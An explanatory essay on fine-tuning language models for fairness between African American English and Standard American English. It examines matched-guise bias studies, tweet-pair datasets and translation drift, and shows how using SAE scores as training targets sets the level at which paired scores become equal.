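# Using Standard American English scores as the target when fine-tuning a language model for dialect fairness

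## Dialect pairs, model judgments and the idea of equal scores

People use language models to judge writing, for instance when screening job applicants. These models often rate a text in African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many African Americans speak, lower than a text with the same meaning in Standard American English (SAE), the variety taught in US schools and expected in formal settings. One remedy is to fine-tune the model on pairs of such texts until it gives both the score it originally gave the SAE text. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) did this with tweets in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. Their method treats the SAE scores as correct for both dialects, a choice they defend in a few sentences.

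### Two varieties with rules

AAE has its own grammar. In December 1996 the school board of Oakland, California, decided to take its pupils' home variety into account when teaching them SAE, and newspapers ridiculed the idea. Within weeks the Linguistic Society of America, in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* (1997), called the variety "systematic and rule-governed like all natural speech varieties".

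In AAE, "Sue be singing" means that Sue usually sings, according to APiCS Online's *Survey chapter* on the variety. It does not mean that she is singing now. Linguists call this habitual "be". ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns* notes that SAE has no such marker and needs an adverb like "always". A researcher quoted by UMass gives the example of Billy, a well-behaved boy who gets into a single scuffle in the school yard. Billy fights, "but he don't be fighting", because he doesn't fight habitually.

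AAE speakers can also leave out the copula (forms such as "is" and "are"), but only under conditions that the linguist Geoffrey Pullum sets out in *African American Vernacular English Is Not Standard English with Mistakes*. The copula must be in the present tense, and it can't be stressed, negated, in the first person or at the start of a clause. In his example "I don't think you ready, are you?", speakers can drop the "are" before "ready" but must keep the one in "are you?" A third feature is negative concord, where one negation is marked on several words, as in "I ain't never seen nothin' like it". Standard Italian does the same in *Non ha telefonato nessuno* ("Nobody called"), literally "not has telephoned no one".

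AAE has grammatical rules, so people can get it wrong. Pullum discusses a 1996 newspaper column whose writer invented an AAE-speaking cab driver and had him ask "What you be talkin' 'bout" to refer to the conversation he was hearing at that moment. This is ungrammatical in AAE because "be" there can only refer to a habit.

Some African Americans speak AAE natively, some learn it as a second variety, and some do not speak it. Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, add that some AAE speakers are not African American.

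Researchers disagree over what to call African American English (AAE), partly because the names cover different speech. ORAAL, a University of Oregon website, summarises the linguist Sharese King's view that linguists can use a name to reflect what members of the group call themselves, to show how they see the variety's relation to English or to creole languages, or to specify which African Americans they are studying. John Rickford keeps the word "Vernacular" in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) to distinguish casual, nonstandard speech from everything else African Americans speak, including standard English. The term African American Language deliberately covers all ages, classes and regions. Erica Britt and Tracey Weldon chose AAE in part because most speakers think of themselves as speakers of English. The standard variety also has more than one name, and ORAAL calls it White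 Mainstream English. The difference between AAE and AAVE matters less in work on language models, because papers using either term often use the same tweets.

### From matched voices to matched prompts

To find out whether people judge a speaker by dialect, a researcher has to keep everything else the same. Wallace Lambert and three colleagues found a way to do this, the matched-guise test, in Canada in 1960. Soukup quotes their procedure in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*. Four bilingual men each recorded the same two-and-a-half-minute passage of philosophical prose in both French and English, and two other men recorded one version each as filler. Listeners then rated what they took to be ten different speakers. The reasoning was that any difference between a bilingual man's ratings in his two "guises" had to come from the language.

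Soukup doubts that the disguise is needed. In a pilot in Oman, a man recognised his aunt in both recordings and still rated her as much less educated when she spoke Baluchi than when she spoke Arabic. This is only one listener, but his ratings suggest that a language variety can affect a judgment even when the judge knows who is talking.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, applied the test to language models, using written texts instead of voices. One of their AAE texts begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE partner begins "I am so happy". They put each text into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave various adjectives as the next word. For each adjective, they took the logarithm of its probability after the AAE text divided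 by its probability after the SAE text, then averaged over all pairs. If "lazy" has a probability of 0.02 after the AAE text and 0.01 after the SAE text, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A positive average means that the model associates the adjective more strongly with AAE. Hofmann and colleagues call the resulting prejudice covert because the prompts never mention race or dialect.

Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models: GPT2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT3.5 and GPT4. The adjectives that the models associated with AAE were more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in surveys since 1933. For GPT2, RoBERTa and T5, the top five adjectives included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". When asked openly about Black people, the same models gave far more positive answers.

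The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. The jobs they linked least to AAE speakers, such as professor and economist, require a degree, while the jobs they linked most included cook and guard. In mock trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of AAE cases and 22.8% of SAE cases, though one version of T5 went against this trend. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that no court works like this. They excluded all other evidence so that only dialect could affect the verdict.

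Hofmann and colleagues concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could explain the results, after running the test with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text. They also tested eight features of AAE one at a time, including habitual "be" and the missing copula, and each was enough to elicit the stereotypes.

The usual remedies did not help either. Larger models processed AAE text better but showed more covert prejudice. Training on human feedback, in which people's preferences between answers steer the model, improved only the model's explicit descriptions of African Americans. On a favorability scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives for African Americans named as such rose from 0.22 in GPT3 to 1.05 in GPT3.5. The adjectives for AAE speakers went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that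 this is because common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two varieties equally. Training on dialect pairs is an attempt to supply such examples.

These models are old, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) ran a matched-guise test on housing judgments with ten models. All ten associated more negative adjectives with AAE than with SAE, and Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall.

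### The 2,019 pairs

Hofmann and colleagues, and later Kondapally and colleagues, used the same existing collection of matched texts. It was built from tweets gathered by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, who collected tweets with location data and fitted a statistical model linking a tweet's language to the census demographics of the place it came from. They identified 830,000 tweets aligned with African American demographics. This alignment is a probability about a tweet's language and does not establish who wrote the tweet.

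For *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (2020), Groenwold, Ou and colleagues randomly sampled tweets of at least 15 words for which that probability was at least 99.9%. They removed hashtags and emoji and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rewrite each tweet in SAE. This produced 2,019 pairs, averaging about 21 words in AAE and 22 in SAE.

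Workers had to translate the AAE tweets into the English of professional communication. They were to keep the intent, sentence structure and approximate length, but correct the punctuation, delete emoticons and replace acronyms, so "lol" might become "That's funny". They were also to keep swear words, except the n-word. In the worked example, "the hubby is out kickin it for him and his brutha bday" becomes "my husband is celebrating for his and his brother's birthday". The SAE half of a pair is therefore more formal and tidier than the AAE half, as well as grammatically different, and it is always a translation rather than an original tweet.

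Groenwold and colleagues screened workers by location and approval rate, not by knowledge of AAE, and they acknowledged that outsiders often misunderstand the variety. As a check, they showed 156 of the pairs to people who described themselves as native AAE speakers or as able to switch between the two varieties. The native speakers judged 90% of the pairs equivalent, and the switchers 95%. These rates are good but leave some doubt about what some pairs can show.

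They built the collection to test GPT-2, but it also showed a dialect gap in a simpler tool, a standard sentiment classifier. The classifier labelled the last five words negative in 57.65% of the AAE tweets and 49.88% of the SAE versions.

### Ratings, training and two ways to measure a gap

Kondapally and colleagues ask the model for a number, whereas Hofmann and colleagues looked at adjectives. The prompt names a trait, such as intelligence or rudeness, and the model rates how strongly the tweet shows it, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (strongly). Because answers can vary from run to run, they run each prompt five times and keep the majority answer.

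Changing those answers takes fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs an input with a target, here the score the model should output. Suppose the target for a tweet is 4 and the model gives "4" a probability of only 0.2. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make "4" more probable. Over many examples the model learns to produce the targets, whether or not they are right, and, if the training generalises, to give similar scores to tweets that weren't in the training set.

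Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which takes fewer computing resources than adjusting every weight. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. A typical block of weights might be a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or almost 17 million. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin grids, say 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many.

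What they wanted from the training was counterfactual fairness. Write f(x) for the score that a model gives to a text x, and x′ for the same text with only the dialect changed. The model is counterfactually fair on that pair if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest difference one is willing to tolerate. With ε = 0 the scores have to be identical. Kondapally and colleagues adapted the idea from work by Garg and colleagues, who swapped identity words in a text, "gay" for "straight" for example, and trained a model to respond alike to both versions.

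Two measures show how far a model is from giving both texts in a pair equal scores. The score gap is the average absolute difference between the two scores in a pair. (Kondapally and colleagues call theirs "normalized", but their formula is this plain average.) Cohen's d for paired scores keeps the direction of the difference. It is the mean of the differences, SAE minus AAE, divided by their standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A positive d means that SAE texts score higher, which is flattering if the trait is intelligence but unflattering if it is rudeness.

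Here are four invented pairs, scored for intelligence:

| Pair | SAE score | AAE score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The score gap is (1 + 0 + 2 + 1) / 4 = 1. For Cohen's d, the mean difference is 2 / 4 = 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.29, so d is about 0.39. The fourth pair adds to the gap but lowers d because it favours AAE.

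The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that after training, the AAE text in pair 3 scores 3, the one in pair 4 scores 2, and the other scores stay the same. The differences are now 1, 0, 1 and 0. The gap has halved to 0.5, but d has more than doubled to about 0.87, because the mean difference is unchanged and the spread around it is much smaller. A rise in d after fine-tuning therefore does not necessarily mean that the scores have moved further apart.

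Neither measure depends on how high the scores are. The fairness condition doesn't either, and it stays the same if x and x′ are swapped. If the SAE text starts at 4 and the AAE text at 2, changing the scores to 4 and 4, 2 and 2, or 3 and 3 would satisfy the condition. Fine-tuning needs a specific target score for each text, which the condition doesn't provide.

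## Should two texts with the same intent get the same score?

Kondapally and colleagues argue in one sentence that the two tweets in a pair express the same intent, so their scores "should be equivalent". They cite *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018), the source of their definition of fairness. But Garg and colleagues ask for equal outputs only when both texts have the same correct answer, which a shared intent doesn't guarantee.

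### Intent, meaning, tone and style

Two writers have the same intent if they want to communicate the same thing. Their texts can still differ in meaning (what the words assert), tone (the attitude they convey) or style (spelling, punctuation, formality).

A translator has to paraphrase habitual "be" in SAE, and the choice of paraphrase can change the meaning. *Uses of the habitual marker*, in the Atlas of Pidgin and Creole Language Structures Online, translates "She be telling people she eight" as either she "is always telling" people this or she "generally tells" them. In SAE, the first often sounds like a complaint and the second doesn't. A rater could reasonably find one less calm than the other, though both translate the same sentence.

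For *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues (2023) asked four speakers of African American English to rewrite texts in Standard American English, keeping the meaning and tone as close to the original as they could. The annotators found that 26 of the 372 texts had no Standard American English counterpart, and the team dropped them.

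In some of the remaining pairs, the rewrite still lost some of the original's intensity. One text reads "Since RED gone, my HEAD gone & dats thee ONLY shit WRK". The rewrite ends "and that's the only thing working", which means the same but sounds much calmer without the capitals and the swear word. Across the collection, the average number of words from a list of offensive terms fell from 0.33 to 0.25 per text, and for the tweets it fell from 0.78 to 0.54.

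Some speakers use words on such lists without meaning them as insults. In another of the texts, the speaker uses the n-word to mean "me". The human annotator wrote "let me know", which keeps the reference but loses any familiarity the word carried. GPT-4 wrote "inform someone", which makes the request about somebody else. The SAE versions in the 2,019 tweet pairs that Kondapally and colleagues used presumably lack the word, because Groenwold and colleagues told their workers to translate it.

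The SAE version of a text can also differ in style. Kondapally and colleagues give a pair in which the AAE tweet begins "He up stairs right now" and ends "its about to go down nite nite". The SAE version adds "is", makes "upstairs" one word, adds an apostrophe to "its", respells "nite nite" and splits the run-on into three sentences. Only the added "is" concerns AAE grammar, since plenty of SAE speakers write "nite" too.

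The model that rated this pair side by side gave both versions the same scores for intelligence, stupidity, politeness and rudeness. The large gaps were in incoherence and unsophistication, where the AAE tweet got 5 and the SAE version got 2, and in articulation, where they got 2 and 4. Some of this difference may be a fair reaction to a run-on sentence. We can't tell how much from this pair, because the two versions differ in both grammar and tidiness. A better comparison would put the AAE tweet next to an equally untidy SAE one.

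### What the model is judging

The prompts tell the model to rate the "content" of each tweet. If only content counts, dialect should make no difference and the case for equal scores looks simple. (The side-by-side prompt muddies this a little, because it has the model list the scores under "Person 1" and "Person 2".)

The twelve traits come in six opposed pairs: intelligence and stupidity, calmness and aggression, politeness and rudeness, determination and laziness, sophistication and unsophistication, articulation and incoherence. Rudeness depends on what somebody says and the attitude behind it. Readers can't tell from a missing "is" whether the writer is lazy or clever. So if two texts match in meaning and tone, they should get equal scores on these traits. Sophistication and articulation are harder to judge because they partly describe how a text is written.

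In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) measured how much the gap depends on the kind of judgment. Törnberg wrote 35 pairs of texts, 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, each with an AAE and an SAE version that had the same propositional content, and asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about them. The table gives the average share of yes answers for the AAE version minus the share for the SAE version.

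| Judgment | AAE minus SAE |
|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 |
| Hireable | −0.305 |
| Intelligent | −0.179 |
| Self-disciplined | −0.148 |
| Toxic | +0.091 |
| Angry | +0.153 |

On average, the models rated the AAE version as professional in tone 77 percentage points less often than the Standard American English version. The gap for intelligence was 18 points.

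Törnberg regards these gaps as prejudice. Since AAE is rule-governed, nothing in the language itself justifies marking it down for professional tone or education, and the models must have picked up its low prestige from their training data. Kondapally and colleagues chose their traits for reasons that fit this view. They included articulation and incoherence because clinicians who don't know AAE often mistake it for a speech disorder, and sophistication because people tend to see standard dialects as more refined. On this view, a gap in these traits is the bias that the test is meant to find.

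Some of the score differences arguably reflect real differences between the texts. In many American workplaces, "professional tone" means SAE in practice, so a model that rates an AAE message as not professional in tone may be describing the convention correctly, whether or not the convention is fair. A tweet full of slang and abbreviations is also less formal than an edited version of it, in any dialect.

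This reply is convincing for formality but much weaker for coherence, because a text that follows its dialect's grammar is coherent to readers who know that grammar. Language Jones' *African American English and Cross Dialect Comprehension* (2018) lists features of AAE that people who don't speak it fail to understand, and in those cases the problem is with the reader. Convention also doesn't explain why models rate AAE writers as less intelligent or less self-disciplined.

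If "professional tone" just means "written in Standard American English", no text in African American English can ever be rated professional, and the question only detects dialect. An employer who wants to know whether an email is courteous and to the point would do better to ask about those qualities directly.

Equal scores are easiest to defend when a question has a right answer, because that answer doesn't depend on the question's dialect. For *One Language, Many Gaps*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired AAE speakers to rewrite 1,216 standard-English problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. Other AAE speakers checked that the results sounded natural, and non-speakers checked that the numbers and conditions were unchanged. Averaged over models, the pass rate under direct prompting was 0.597 for the standard versions and 0.529 for the AAE ones. That drop is a failure on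 any view of fairness. There is no answer key for how intelligent a tweet is, so Kondapally and colleagues have to take their targets from the model's own scores.

### Pairs whose correct scores differ

Garg and colleagues call a text x and its altered version x′ an asymmetric counterfactual if the two should not get the same output, meaning that their correct labels, y(x) and y(x′), differ.

Garg and colleagues, who study toxicity classifiers, treat "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" as a symmetric pair because neither is toxic, although a baseline classifier gave the first a 98% chance of being toxic and the second 2%. "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" form an asymmetric pair because people use "gay" as an insult, but not "straight". A classifier forced to treat them alike might let the insult through. Garg and colleagues warn that requiring equal scores for such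 pairs can hurt the more vulnerable group. They therefore limit the fairness condition to symmetric pairs, and in one version of their training they applied it only to comments that human raters had labelled non-toxic.

A dialect pair can become asymmetric in more ways because the rewriting changes many words at once. If the SAE version drops a swear word meant to insult, the AAE tweet is ruder. Training the model to move the tweet's score towards the SAE score then makes the model too lenient.

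The error can also hurt the AAE writer. One text in the collection by Deas and colleagues reads "been wilding since a juvi, she was a good girl". The human annotator understood the first part as "I was wild since I was a juvenile", but ChatGPT produced "I have been behaving recklessly since my time in juvenile detention". If a pair used ChatGPT's version and the model scored it as more aggressive because it mentions detention, the AAE text's target score would be based on a criminal past that, on the annotator's reading, its writer never mentioned.

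Reclaimed words raise the question of who decides the correct label. A reader who knows how the speaker is using the n-word may find the original and a neutral rewrite equally polite, while a reader who takes the word as a slur will find the original less polite. Equal scores are correct for this pair only if the first reader is right, and counting offensive words can't settle that.

A filter might be able to find asymmetric pairs automatically. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020) describes one for swapped identity words. It compares the likelihoods GPT-2 assigns to the original and altered sentences, and excludes a pair from the bias training when the difference suggests that the meaning has shifted.

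A likelihood filter would probably work poorly on dialect pairs, because language models generally assign lower probability to AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Phi-4's perplexity was 26.7 on SAE continuations of SAE text and 123.9 on AAE continuations of AAE text. The filter would tend to discard the pairs with the most AAE, including good ones.

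People who know AAE can better judge whether two texts have the same intent. Native speakers rejected 10% of the pairs that Groenwold and colleagues showed them. If that sample is typical, they would reject about 200 of the 2,019 pairs. Kondapally and colleagues don't describe any step for removing such pairs.

### Measuring translation drift

Translation drift is an unintended change in meaning or tone when somebody rewrites a text in another dialect. A score gap between the two versions could come from this drift instead of the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses a corpus called REAL-AAE to try to separate the two effects.

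The dataset began as 17,495 AAE tweets of at least ten words, from the same collection that Groenwold and colleagues had sampled. Google's Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into SAE and then back into AAE. Sixteen attempts failed, ten of them because the safety filter blocked the tweet. That left 17,479 triplets, each with the original tweet, its SAE version and the back-translated AAE version.

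Next they had six models label the sentiment of every text as positive, neutral or negative. The simplest measure, Dialect Group Invariance or DGI, is the share of pairs in which the original and the SAE version get the same label. Its weakness is that a low value could be the translator's fault. So the team added a conditional version:

cDGI = Pr(y_AAE = y_SAE | y_AAE = y_back)

Here each y is the label a model gives to one of the three texts. The bar means "given that", so the measure counts only triplets in which the original and the back-translation get the same label. If the translation into SAE lost something important, the back-translation would be unlikely to restore it, and the label would often change. The team also required that native speakers had judged the back-translation to be natural AAE.

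Suppose 80 out of 100 triplets pass these tests, and in 64 of those 80 the SAE version also gets the same label. Then cDGI is 64/80 = 0.8. In the other 16, the label was the same before and after the round trip but different for the SAE version in the middle.

The last column below gives the share of the original disagreement that is left after conditioning, (1 − cDGI) / (1 − DGI).

| Model | DGI | cDGI | Disagreement left |
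|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.849 | 0.866 | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 0.814 | 0.827 | 93% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.795 | 0.815 | 90% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.780 | 0.792 | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled) | 0.491 | 0.583 | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.468 | 0.525 | 89% |

Conditioning raises agreement by 0.01 to 0.09, and the rise is within the margin of error for four of the six models. Between 82% and 95% of the disagreement remains. The team concludes that drift explains only a small part of the disagreement and that the rest mostly reflects dialect.

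That is good evidence that drift isn't the only cause, but the percentages probably overstate the share due to dialect because some models are erratic. A model that chose among the three labels at random would have a cDGI of 0.33 without any sensitivity to dialect. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-70B, which have the lowest values, also often changed their label between the two AAE versions of a tweet. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned, gave consistent scores over five runs on the same tweet only 5% to 27% of the time, depending on the trait and dialect.

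The round-trip check can also miss errors because the same model translates in both directions and can reverse its own mistakes. If Gemini mistranslated "juvi" as "juvenile detention" in the SAE version, it could still translate that back to "juvi". The two AAE texts would match, and the mistake in the SAE text would count as dialect bias. Changes in tone can also go undetected if the model removes a swear word when translating into SAE and adds one when translating back.

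The tone may have shifted. As a separate check, the team ran an ordinary sentiment classifier on all the pairs. It labeled the SAE version more positive than the tweet 2,154 times and more negative 1,091 times. Either the classifier is biased against AAE or Gemini made the tweets a little nicer, and these counts don't show which.

Three native AAE speakers, all members of the research team, checked 2,000 of the triplets. They answered whether the SAE version had the same meaning as the tweet, whether it preserved the sentiment, and whether each AAE text sounded natural. The paper's headline figure of 91.3% "semantic agreement" is easy to misread. It is the share of examples on which all three gave the same answer about meaning, and that answer could have been that the meaning had changed. (The team does say that a single answer dominated several of the questions.)

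The REAL-AAE annotators answered no questions about emphasis, formality or style. Sentiment covers only part of tone, since a furious tweet and a mildly annoyed one are both negative, but Deas and colleagues had annotators rate meaning and tone separately. The REAL-AAE annotators came from the West Coast, the Northeast and the Mid-Atlantic, and the team says it should add Southern speakers. Most importantly, nobody asked them whether the two texts deserved the same score for intelligence or sophistication, which the equal-intent premise requires.

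### The derived text sets the target

In REAL-AAE, as in the 2,019 pairs, the SAE text is a translation of an AAE tweet. Starting from real tweets gives researchers AAE as people write it, whereas AAE made from SAE by rule tends to understate models' difficulty with the dialect. Lin and colleagues found that inserting AAE features into their standard-English questions hurt the models' performance less than having AAE speakers rewrite the questions.

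The direction of translation determines which text contains any drift in meaning. Kondapally and colleagues use the SAE score as the target for both texts, and the SAE text is the translation. If the translator misread the tweet, softened it or tidied it up, that change affects the target.

Suppose a model scores an AAE tweet 4 for rudeness and its SAE translation 2. One point of the difference comes from prejudice against the dialect, and the other from an insult the translator left out. The tweet's fair score is 3, but training uses 2 as the target, which removes both the prejudice and a point of real rudeness. The score gap falls to zero whether it came from prejudice or from a real difference in rudeness, so measuring the gap can't reveal the mistake.

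A poor translation would have affected only the AAE question in the problems that Lin and colleagues used, but with the tweets it makes the answer key unreliable.

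## How the choice of target sets the level at which scores become equal

The fairness condition requires the two scores to be equal but doesn't set their level. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, make the same point about rules that require equal treatment of groups. A classifier can accept equal shares of Black and white applicants by accepting everyone, no one or any share in between. Whoever trains the model has to choose the level, and Kondapally and colleagues chose it when they used the SAE scores as targets.

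### A formula for the common score

Suppose a model gives the SAE text of a pair the score s and the AAE text the score a. A developer wants to replace both with one common score t, while changing the original scores as little as possible. The usual measure of change is squared distance. A weight w, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the developer minds moving the SAE score, and 1 − w does the same for the AAE score. The cost of choosing t is then

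w(t − s)² + (1 − w)(t − a)²

The slope of this curve is 2w(t − s) + 2(1 − w)(t − a), which is zero at the lowest point. Solving for t gives

t = ws + (1 − w)a

So the common score t is a weighted average of the SAE score s and the AAE score a, where w is the weight on s. Treating the SAE score as the truth means w = 1 and t = s, treating the AAE score as the truth means w = 0 and t = a, and w = ½ gives the midpoint. The AAE score moves by w times the original difference, and the SAE score moves by the rest.

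If the weights are equal and the distances are not squared, the penalty is proportional to |t − s| + |t − a|. When s is 2 and a is 4, this sum is 0 + 2 at t = 2, 1 + 1 at t = 3, and 1.7 + 0.3 at t = 3.7. Every value from s to a gives the same total, so the aim of changing the scores as little as possible no longer determines a single level. Unequal weights do determine one, but it is always one of the two original scores. With w = 0.51, for example, the penalty is lowest at t = s.

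The table applies the formula to the average scores LLaMA-3.1-8B gave when it rated both texts of a pair side by side. These averages only illustrate the arithmetic. For training, Kondapally and colleagues used the scores the model gave when it rated SAE tweets one at a time.

| Trait | w = 1 (SAE average) | w = ½ (midpoint) | w = 0 (AAE average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | 1.93 | 2.54 | 3.14 |
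| Rudeness | 2.37 | 2.76 | 3.15 |
| Articulation | 3.84 | 3.44 | 3.03 |

The score gap is zero in every column. But on the prompt's scale, 2 means "a small level" of a trait and 3 means "a moderate level", so the model would rate the average tweet as slightly incoherent under one reference and moderately incoherent under the other.

The midpoint is hard to use as a target because the model has to answer in whole numbers. If a pair scores 2 and 3, the midpoint of 2.5 isn't an allowed answer, and rounding it gives one of the two original scores. A developer could instead train on 2 half the time and 3 the other half, but the model's answers would then vary from run to run.

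### Who a cut-off affects

Suppose a website hides every tweet with a rudeness score of 3 or more, and a pair of tweets has the average scores, 2.37 for the SAE version and 3.15 for the AAE version. Before training, the site hides only the AAE tweet. After training with the SAE score or the midpoint as the target, it hides neither. With the AAE score as the target, it hides both. If the site lowers its cut-off to 2.5, training toward the midpoint also leads it to hide both.

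Individual pairs can differ considerably from the average. The rudeness scores have a standard deviation of 1.76 in both dialects. Given the average scores, the largest possible standard deviation on a five-point scale is about 1.9 for SAE and 2.0 for AAE, so many individual scores must be close to 1 or 5. If a pair scores 1 in SAE and 5 in AAE, the midpoint is 3, and the site hides both tweets, as it would if the target were the AAE score.

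Using the midpoint as the target can also fail to help anyone. If an employer keeps only texts that score at least 3.5 for articulation, the SAE text in the average pair passes with a score of 3.84 and the AAE text fails with 3.03. Both pass when the SAE score is the target, but both fail when the target is the midpoint of 3.44, so the SAE writer loses a place and the AAE writer gains nothing.

*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that a decision changes only if the cut-off lies between the old score and the new one. If the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 5, the chance that a text's decision changes is the distance its score moves, divided by 4. For the average rudeness pair, the distances the two scores move add up to 0.78 under any reference from w = 0 to w = 1, so the expected number of changed decisions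 is always about 0.2 per pair.

If SAE scores are the target, the only change is that the site stops hiding some AAE tweets. Using AAE scores instead would only make it start hiding some SAE tweets.

The choice of target also affects rankings, so it matters even to an employer who compares applicants without using a cut-off. For example, if one applicant's text scores 4 for intelligence in SAE and 2 in AAE, and another's scores 3 in both, the first applicant ranks higher if the SAE score is the target and lower if the AAE score is. They tie if the target is the midpoint of the two scores.

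### Copying a label or penalising a difference

A developer may never write down a value for w, but the training method implies one. With x as the SAE text of a pair and x′ as the AAE text, a squared-error version of Kondapally and colleagues' training would minimise

(f(x) − s)² + (f(x′) − s)²

where s is a fixed number, recorded before training. This loss is one-sided. It keeps the SAE score where it was and moves the AAE score to it.

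Garg and colleagues also copied labels, in what they call counterfactual augmentation. They swapped the identity word in a comment and added the new version to the training data with the original comment's label. They copied labels from comments about gay people to versions about straight people and the reverse, so neither group was the reference. The labels came from human raters, whereas Kondapally and colleagues always copy the model's own scores from SAE to AAE.

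Garg and colleagues also tried penalising the difference between the two outputs, which they call counterfactual logit pairing. A logit is a classifier's raw output before the classifier converts it to a probability. For each comment x with human label y, and a version x′ with a different identity word, the loss is

J(f(x), y) + λ|g(x) − g(x′)|

Here J is the task loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the human label, g is the logit, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is symmetric, since swapping x and x′ leaves it unchanged. The task loss is needed to rule out a model that gives every text the same score, which would have a penalty of zero but be useless. The task loss also determines the score level.

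The tweet pairs have no human labels, so a developer who wanted to use a symmetric penalty here could put the model's original scores in the task loss:

w(f(x) − s)² + (1 − w)(f(x′) − a)² + λ(f(x) − f(x′))²

Now λ controls how much of the gap closes, and w controls the value at which the scores meet. For the average rudeness pair with equal weights, setting λ = 1 changes the scores from 2.37 and 3.15 to about 2.68 and 2.84. As λ grows, both scores approach 2.76.

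A small change in the code can turn this symmetric penalty into a one-sided one. During training, the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust each of the model's weights to reduce the loss. Programmers can block the gradient for one of the two outputs, so that the training procedure treats that output as a fixed number. If they block it for the SAE text, the penalty only moves the AAE score towards the SAE score. Without a task loss for the AAE text pulling the other way, the pair ends up at s, as if the SAE score had been the target all along. The formula for the penalty looks the same on paper. (The SAE score might still drift, because the model processes both texts with the same weights. Training on SAE texts with their original scores, as Kondapally and colleagues do, helps to prevent this.)

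### Two classifiers with no gap

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on toxicity. They trained small neural networks on Wikipedia comments, drawn from a collection of 160,000, that raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. They measured the average gap on non-toxic comments from another forum, using 35 identity words that had been used in training. Another method, blindness, replaced all these words with a single placeholder. The last two columns of the table show the toxicity scores for a pair of harmless sentences.

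| Method | Average gap | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness and logit pairing both removed the gap, but they left the scores at very different levels. Garg and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as toxic. By that standard, blindness still misclassified the sentence about gay people and also made the model misclassify the one about straight people. It raised "Some people are Jewish" from 0.28 to 0.61 and "Some people are Muslim" from 0.46 to 0.61, so these two harmless sentences were also classified as toxic. Logit pairing classified all four sentences correctly, even though blindness had the smaller average gap.

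On its own, the placeholder scored 0.54 for toxicity, while identity words scored 0.12 on average under logit pairing. Both levels resulted from training, and neither is the midpoint of the original scores, which is 0.5. A likely reason the placeholder scored so high is that it stands for every identity word at once, including words like "gay" that appear often in toxic comments.

Logit pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the uncorrected classifier had caught, and caught 20 that the uncorrected classifier had missed. In 27 of the 83, the pair was asymmetric, so equal scores were the wrong goal. The lower score level could explain many of the other 56, since a borderline comment can fall below the cut-off when its identity word adds less to the score. The standard measure of overall performance didn't reflect these misses, as it was between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method.

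Augmentation is the closest of these methods to what Kondapally and colleagues did, and it worked worst. On a set of artificial non-toxic sentences, it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. This is weak evidence about their experiment, because a small network that learns to label comments from scratch is very different from a fine-tuned language model. But it shows that giving two texts the same label in training doesn't guarantee that they get the same score afterwards.

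### Levelling up and levelling down

Equality can come from raising the worse-off group or lowering the better-off one. Philosophers call the second route levelling down, and many object to it because it can leave some people worse off without helping anyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of Jackson, Mississippi, which closed all its public swimming pools when a court ordered it to desegregate them. The US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

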